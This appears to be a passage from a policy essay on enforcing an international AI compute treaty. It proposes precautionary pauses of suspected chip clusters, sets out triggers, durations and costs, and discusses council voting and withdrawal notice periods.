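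The committee would deal with late reports, wrong chip counts and small errors in FLOP totals. It could ask for a correction, send technical help and close the case without finding a breach. But every secret run is also a reporting failure, so a government caught with one would call it a paperwork error and ask for the committee's help, and could then spend months agreeing on a plan. The treaty therefore needs to let the committee keep a case only if inspectors confirm that the run stayed below the limit, and to ensure that opening a case never delays a pause.

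The book draft already contains parts of the second step. Its agency can have unverifiable chips switched off, and it can order a pause if monitoring of a declared run reveals worrying abilities or behaviour. Baker and colleagues call a similar measure a "precautionary pause" and reserve it for emergencies. They also advise requiring several parties to approve enforcement when a verification system can also shut chips down. Under the combination, governments would give that approval in advance by writing the conditions for a pause into the treaty.

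A pause might begin if an operator refused to hand over its power and network records, or if it could not account within 24 hours for an amount of computing large enough to exceed the limit. The pause would cover only the suspected chips. The operator would have to stop them, preserve the records and seal every copy of the model. The pause would end when inspectors had accounted for the computing, or after 14 days of full access in which they found no violation. The council could lift it sooner by a two-thirds vote in which the accused state did not take part.

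In the best case, the pause would begin after 24 hours, when the three-day run would be about a third complete and the ten-times-larger run 3 per cent complete. If the suspicion arose too late to stop the run, the order would at least make it illegal to use or copy the finished model. Until chips have reliable switches, the government would have to enforce the pause itself, with inspectors checking that the power was off. Ansari rates physical inspection as possible with current technology.

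If the government refused, the council would have a much easier case, as the OPCW did when Syria missed its deadline. It would only have to prove that an order arrived on Monday and the chips were still running on Wednesday, not that the original suspicion was correct.

Baker and colleagues warn that pauses could have a high economic cost. Elsewhere they assume a price of $2 an hour for an H100. At that price, idling 10,000 chips for two weeks would cost about $6.7 million, not counting lost business. A major power could afford that, and the treaty body could compensate an operator it had wrongly suspected. Pausing a million chips for the same period would cost about $670 million, which is one reason to confine the order to the suspected site.

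A harder problem is that the secretariat would in practice become the judge. Its staff could stop a company's most important project before any government had voted, and a rival government could feed them misleading intelligence to get the project stopped. The secretariat should therefore base a pause on its own measurements or on the operator's refusal to provide records. Pauses would probably have to apply to military data centres too, since a government that wanted to cheat could otherwise put its chips there. Some governments may refuse to join because of that requirement alone.

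The council would then have weeks or months to decide whether the state was responsible, whether it had told the truth and what consequences should follow. Taking that long would do less harm than under the existing drafts, because the suspected chips would be off in the meantime. The accused state would not vote, and the council would publish its reasons.

The United States or China could still defy the council, or withdraw before it ruled. Finke recommends four months' notice of withdrawal, instead of the 12 in the MIRI drafts, so that members could respond if a country outside the agreement began to catch up. The shorter notice would also make it easier for a state under investigation to leave before a ruling. Drafters could delay withdrawal until any open case had ended, but a government determined to leave might ignore that clause too.
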